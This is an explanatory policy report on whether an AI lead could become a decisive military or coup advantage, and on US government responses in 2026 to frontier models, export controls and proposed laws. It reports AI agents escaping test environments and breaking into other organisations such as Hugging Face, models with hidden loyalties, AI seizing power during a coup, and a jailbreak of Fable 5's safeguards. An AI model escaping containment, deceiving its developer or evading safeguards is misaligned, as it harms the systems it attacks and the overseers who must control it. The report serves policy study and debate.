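The shortage of weapons would only partly constrain a country that led in AI. A developer can copy a model in minutes, and a cyberattack needs no bombers, but each copy needs chips to run on, and drones or missile defences need factories. Fear of retaliation is an even stronger deterrent than it was in 1949, because Russia and China now have nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union then had only conventional forces. A country seeking dominance would have to disable nearly all of a rival's warheads at once, including any on submarines, and be confident beforehand that this would work.

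A leader would also be unsure how long its lead would last, because developers can't see one another's unreleased models. A government that thought its lead was about to end might hold back or rush to use it while it could.

Moral and political restraint is harder to predict. Bostrom pointed out that human organisations may pass up a chance to dominate because they are unsure of the outcome, disagree among themselves or are content with less. He thought a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these reasons to hold back.

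AI also differs from the bomb in that it can speed up later research. If military research went ten times as fast, a five-month lead would allow as much of it as the entire American nuclear monopoly did. Kokotajlo relied on this kind of reasoning. But that monopoly did not give the United States dominance, mainly because of limited production, the risk of retaliation, and politics, and faster research would directly help with only some of these.

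### When a lead could become decisive

The strongest claims about AI and war assume that these obstacles would disappear. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The comparison is less reassuring for whoever is ahead than it sounds, because the US nuclear monopoly lasted only from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the argument for racing China assumes AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

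For that to happen, the AI would first have to be able to defeat a nuclear-armed state, a much higher standard than outscoring another model. The leader would then have to turn this ability into cyber or physical power before anyone caught up. It would also need to keep its preparations secret, or at least keep rivals unsure about them, and they would have to fail to stop it.

The time this takes depends on the method. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks what materials each method needs and how long someone would need to control the AI. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Suppose a country has a seven-month lead. If it needs two years to build factories for an army of drones, its rivals will have similar AI long before the drones are ready. If it needs two months to prepare a cyberattack on its rivals' military networks,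 it has time, but the attack may not reach missiles on a submarine.

People can agree on most of this and still reach very different estimates. Someone who gives each of the four conditions an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, will put the chance of all four at 41%, while someone who gives each 50% will put it at 6%.

### Why rivals might act first

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead would try to sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. They expect states to fear that the rival will use superintelligence to dominate them, or that the rival will lose control of it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

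A state could begin with covert sabotage of a rival's AI project, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could attack the project's computers openly and finally bomb its data centres. Each side would know the other could do this, so neither would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

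*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These show that states will take serious risks to stop a rival from getting a powerful weapon. But neither case shows that a state would attack a nuclear-armed great power in peacetime, because Germany was already at war with the Allies and Iran was much weaker than its attackers.

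MAIM also requires each side to see what the other is building, and AI progress produces no signal as easy to detect as a nuclear test. Even METR's researchers, who worked inside Anthropic with its cooperation, were unsure how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Under MAIM, a state also has to act before what it fears has happened, whereas under mutual assured destruction it can wait until its enemy attacks.

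*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects could also become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Even a successful strike might only delay a project, because it would destroy chips and buildings but not copies of the model kept elsewhere.

The idea therefore gives more reason to expect dangerous confrontations than to expect peace. The threat could still have some effect, because a leader might slow down or share information to avoid an attack even if nobody knew exactly what would trigger one.

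Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, then a race to build it would make war between great powers more likely. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

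Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If p is the chance that its rival holds back, then

value of holding back = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

The country should hold back if p is greater than two thirds. Inspections could help by raising p. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would always be better, and more trust would not help. So whether governments face a trust dilemma depends on whether they think they could win the race safely. Leaders who believe in a decisive advantage may disagree with Katzke and Futerman about that.

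### Seizing power at home

A lead too small to defeat a foreign power might still be enough to overthrow the government at home. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. It says that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use such AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

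People who plan a coup normally need help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse or warn others. Forethought's main concern is that AI could provide this help instead. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him or her. Someone who helps build a model could give it a loyalty that stays hidden after the government or army adopts it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities that nobody else can match.

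Only the last of these depends directly on a lead, and the lead that matters is the one over the rest of the country. Rival companies could have equally capable AI while the army and courts had nothing comparable. A mild form of exclusive access already exists, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Control of a company can also rest with a few people. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company through a special class of share for as long as enough of them stay.

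None of this means a company could carry out a coup today. Human soldiers still operate most weapons, and current AI agents make too many mistakes to replace a government's staff. The danger would grow if armies gave AI systems control of weapons, or if officials came to depend on a model that only a few people could inspect.

Forethought's scenario also assumes that the AI would stay obedient. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on the LessWrong forum, argues that attempting such a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI with that power and could not easily use other people to control it.

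## How the US government responded in 2026

The US government began 2026 opposed to most AI regulation. By July, officials were deciding when companies could release some of their strongest models, although Congress had given them no explicit power to do so. They relied on a voluntary framework, private requests and, in June, an export-control letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days.

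### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first clash of the year was over how the military could use AI, not over a lead in capability. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the technology, according to Lawfare. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, and officials gave the company until that Friday to accept. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take the software without the company's agreement.

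Anthropic refused to give in, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, note the government had never before applied to an American business. The label bars the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court, so the company and the government were already in a legal dispute when Mythos appeared.

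### The executive order of 2 June

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials wanted both to use the model and to control it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported in May that the White House had considered ways around its own ban to give agencies access. Its cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' sources said this plan was older than Mythos, so the model may have sped up a change that had already begun. Many of the ideas came from an order by President Biden that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

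Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Economic and technology officials worried about delaying new products, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs before they go on sale. But Tech Policy Press points out that even the May draft ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

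He signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking skill to help decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials can choose together. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

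The 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come months before general sale. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, long enough for a 30-day review. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Leading companies now release a new model about every seven weeks, so a model might no longer have been its developer's best by the end of a 90-day review.

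The order also set up a clearing house under the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, in direct response to what Mythos could do. But the test covers only hacking, so a model far ahead in biology or AI research would not qualify unless it was also very good at breaking into computers.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Officials were uneasy about who had access to Mythos even before its successors came out. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan also summarise a Washington Post report that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls. A source close to Anthropic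 said that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm at the government's request.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the voluntary framework was ready. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned on a call with White House officials about something else that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way past its safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model banned.

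On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The NSA's red teams, which test systems by attacking them, reportedly lost access to Mythos too, because they had it through Project Glasswing (Defense One (2026)).

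### The two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything that happened in those two days. The administration's version comes from a post by Sacks, which Fortune (2026) summarised, and from unnamed officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's version comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and from people close to the company.

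| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June order | Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object |
| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
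| Danger of the jailbreak | It unlocked the hacking abilities of Mythos | It found a few minor flaws, all already known |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write one working exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.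 The administration has published no evidence for its view.

The jailbreak also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. The model's few trusted users already had weaker safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no new reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Lutnick instead cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If officials did suspect this, their suspicion would explain the letter's scope much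 better than the jailbreak Amazon discovered does.

Some observers saw the letter as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied this, though Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. He called the result "cartoonish" either way, because the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. Others thought Anthropic had invited the response by warning how dangerous its models were.

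### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

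By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers did not share the view that the old safeguards were inadequate.

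Anthropic also promised the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. This gave the government firm promises on much of what the June order had only invited developers to offer.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale covers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same things without it.

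### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority to control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce can do this through public rules, but an "is-informed" letter is quicker. The letter privately notifies one company that a particular export needs a licence, and it takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one to cut off access to an AI model.

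Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries. To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce used the idea of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's country.

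Lawyers' main doubt is whether a user of Fable 5 receives any technology. The user types a question and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department itself said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

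Commerce could answer that giving access to a model amounts to transferring it, because a foreign company can use the model's answers to train a similar one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. The essay also questions Commerce's use of a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to justify a ban on every foreign national.

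In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if the model does not. But this argument applies to dangerous answers, and would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides dispute. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter may also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

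Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government dropped the controls a week later, before the case had got far.

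### Other powers the president already has

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. According to Lawfare, its main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories, so the act is better suited to making a company supply a model, or information about one, than to stopping a release. The act is also temporary, and Congress had last extended it only through September 2026.

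Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block many dealings with foreigners. The Treasury already uses this law to bar some cloud services to Russia. However, Congress exempted "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. LawAI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists IEEPA among the more promising powers for overseeing AI in general, while a Lawfare article on compulsory vetting quickly dismisses it. The law could plausibly keep a model from foreign users, but vetting would also restrict what an American company sells to Americans.

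Patent secrecy orders would help least. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. AI companies can avoid these orders by not applying for patents, and they already keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets. An order also wouldn't stop a company from selling access to a model that uses the invention.

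Commerce could also publish a general rule for all models above some level of capability. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category for new technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold, but the rule would still depend on treating remote use as an export.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The June letter was a serious threat even though its legal grounds were weak. A company might win in court after a year, but by then its model would be obsolete. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary route.

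Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The officials cited security concerns, but nobody reported a specific flaw. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch. About two weeks after the preview began, the administration cleared the model for general release.

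The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government sets the standard, helps choose who gets early access and decides when the public can have the model. The think tank is left-leaning and often criticizes Trump, but a person familiar with the June letter had used almost the same words to Axios. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and without published criteria it could not have known what would follow a refusal.

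### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump published the next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covered several companies. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls on their models, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making these promises binding.

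The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Auditors who begin in January will probably have little to report before spring, since METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic.

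Judging by the accord's timing and content, its most likely trigger was misbehaviour by AI agents, though officials may have had several reasons. Most of the accord's promises are about whether companies can monitor and control their own models, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. By August, the Center for American Progress was citing several such hacking incidents as a reason for Congress to act.

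### The reported request on cryptography

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The NSA reportedly made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work done by a small team in close coordination with the agency. The Financial Times reported that the agency had issued a public warning that week because of unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, but the results suggested that current encryption might fail sooner than experts had expected.

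In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA then said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency may be distinguishing between slowing AI in general and limiting one line of research, so its denial leaves some doubt about what it asked for.

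If the reports are right, the government went further with this request than it had in June. The request dealt with what companies could research in their own laboratories before they had a product, whereas the executive order and the export letter dealt with who could use a finished model.

### Which trigger moved the government most

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Main trigger | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
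| 2 June | Executive order on early access | New capability: the hacking skill of Mythos | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Export-control letter | Security flaw: the Fable 5 jailbreak, with fears about Chinese access | Compulsory |
| Late June | Limits on GPT-5.6 | New capability | Request |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Probably agent misbehaviour | Voluntary |
| Reported in December | Pause in cryptography research | New capability: unpublished results | Request, disputed by the NSA |

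The government responded most often to new capabilities, and capability probably mattered most even in June, when a minor flaw in Fable 5 became an emergency because the model was at the level of Mythos. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, but officials left those models on sale. An administration official told Axios that they were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

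The flaw explains the speed and force of the response. Officials acted within about a day of Jassy's call, although nobody is known to have used the jailbreak to cause harm. By contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the main federal response on record came about two months later and was voluntary. Officials may fear a foreign spy more than a malfunction. They also already had export controls to keep technology from foreigners, but no comparable law for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

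The government may instead have acted out of distrust of Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration and had its own Pentagon contract. However, OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order. OpenAI complied at once, so nobody knows whether it would have received the same order if it had refused.

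For all of these steps, officials considered whether a model had reached the level of Mythos, not how many months one company was ahead of the others. Rivals can reach a fixed level soon after the leader does, so a review meant for one exceptional model will soon apply to several companies' ordinary products unless the NSA keeps raising its threshold.

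## What new laws would do and who wants them

In 2026 the Trump administration restrained AI companies with requests, voluntary agreements and an export rule of doubtful legality, because Congress had passed no law for the purpose. Three American states and the European Union do have laws on frontier AI, but only the EU's lets officials keep a model off the market. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the federal government that power, and the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for something similar.

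### Laws already on the books

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
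| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU, AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU |

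SB 53 can restrain a company indirectly, because a large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. If the developer has promised not to release a model above some level of danger, releasing one breaks the law. But the developer writes its own promise and can later weaken it. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally, which is useful because a developer can gain a lead months before it releases a model.

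The state fines are small for companies of this size. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU's law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

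Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Leading developers release new models so often that much of a yearly audit could cover models that customers no longer use.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI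 and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the strongest law in force does not cover the period before release, when a company's secret lead would be largest.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. California may also go beyond disclosure. A plan of 18 November would cap recursive self-improvement and allow emergency shutdowns. The cap would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all headquartered in the state, though they could try to move the restricted work elsewhere. Officials would also need to measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research, which METR could only guess at even from inside Anthropic.

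### Three federal bills

The first serious federal text of the year was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that appeared in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it the best federal framework yet proposed, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) still judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state AI laws. Seven weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this is very fast for Congress.

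The July bill also makes it a reportable incident for a model to deceive its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a planned test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the draft left out such deception, though state laws included it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

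Trahan has since revised the bill, and other members of Congress have proposed two stronger ones. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

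| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Internal use | Testing comes before internal use | Approval applies to release | The July version's stated purpose includes development |
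| Limits on growth in capability | Yes | No direct provision | No direct provision |
| Timing | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | – | July version: 180 days for the main rules |

A dash means that Hashim and colleagues give no date. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.

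Claude Mythos Preview shows why covering internal use matters. Anthropic's staff began using the model six weeks before its announcement, and a law like the SAFE AI Act would have required tests before they did. A licence needed only for general release would not have applied to Mythos Preview, though it would have covered Fable 5 in June.

Any of the three would also have given the government a clearer basis for its order against Fable 5. Officials could have cited a power to block dangerous models instead of arguing that answering a foreigner's question is an export. Anthropic would still have disputed that the model was dangerous, but the dispute would have been about the model's abilities rather than the meaning of export law.

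### Who should do the testing

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, supports independent verifiers because legislators can't write perfect rules for a technology that changes so quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued for a competitive market of verifiers the government can rely on. Several organisations could develop better tests in parallel and pay enough to attract people who would not work for a government.

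This model has the same weakness as financial auditing. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Even unpaid evaluators like METR may fear losing access if they criticise a company. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers and could presumably remove bad ones, but would first have to detect their poor work.

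Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for money, but politicians might influence them, which is a serious worry after the order against Fable 5. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he wanted independent monitors inside every AI company, including companies that would not volunteer to have them. Embedding evaluators would at least save time, whoever employs them, because testers who start only when a model is finished may still be working when the next one arrives.

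### The chances of passing

Unlike the June draft, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Bullock dates a wider change of mood in Washington to the announcement of Mythos.

Legislation has still moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and by early December Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors will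 have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have more power.

Narrower bills might pass more easily. One from Democratic Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The most drastic idea is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill. According to its text on congress.wiki, the bill would have officials draw up options, including nationalisation, for controlling superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

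### What the companies want

Some of the pressure for new laws comes from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

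*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises proposals that the heads of three companies made or endorsed within hours of each other on 30 November. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block a model's training as well as its release. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

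David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Companies could also do more without a law. Anthropic, for example, has postponed training its next model by about six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei argues for a law because no company can make its rivals do the same.

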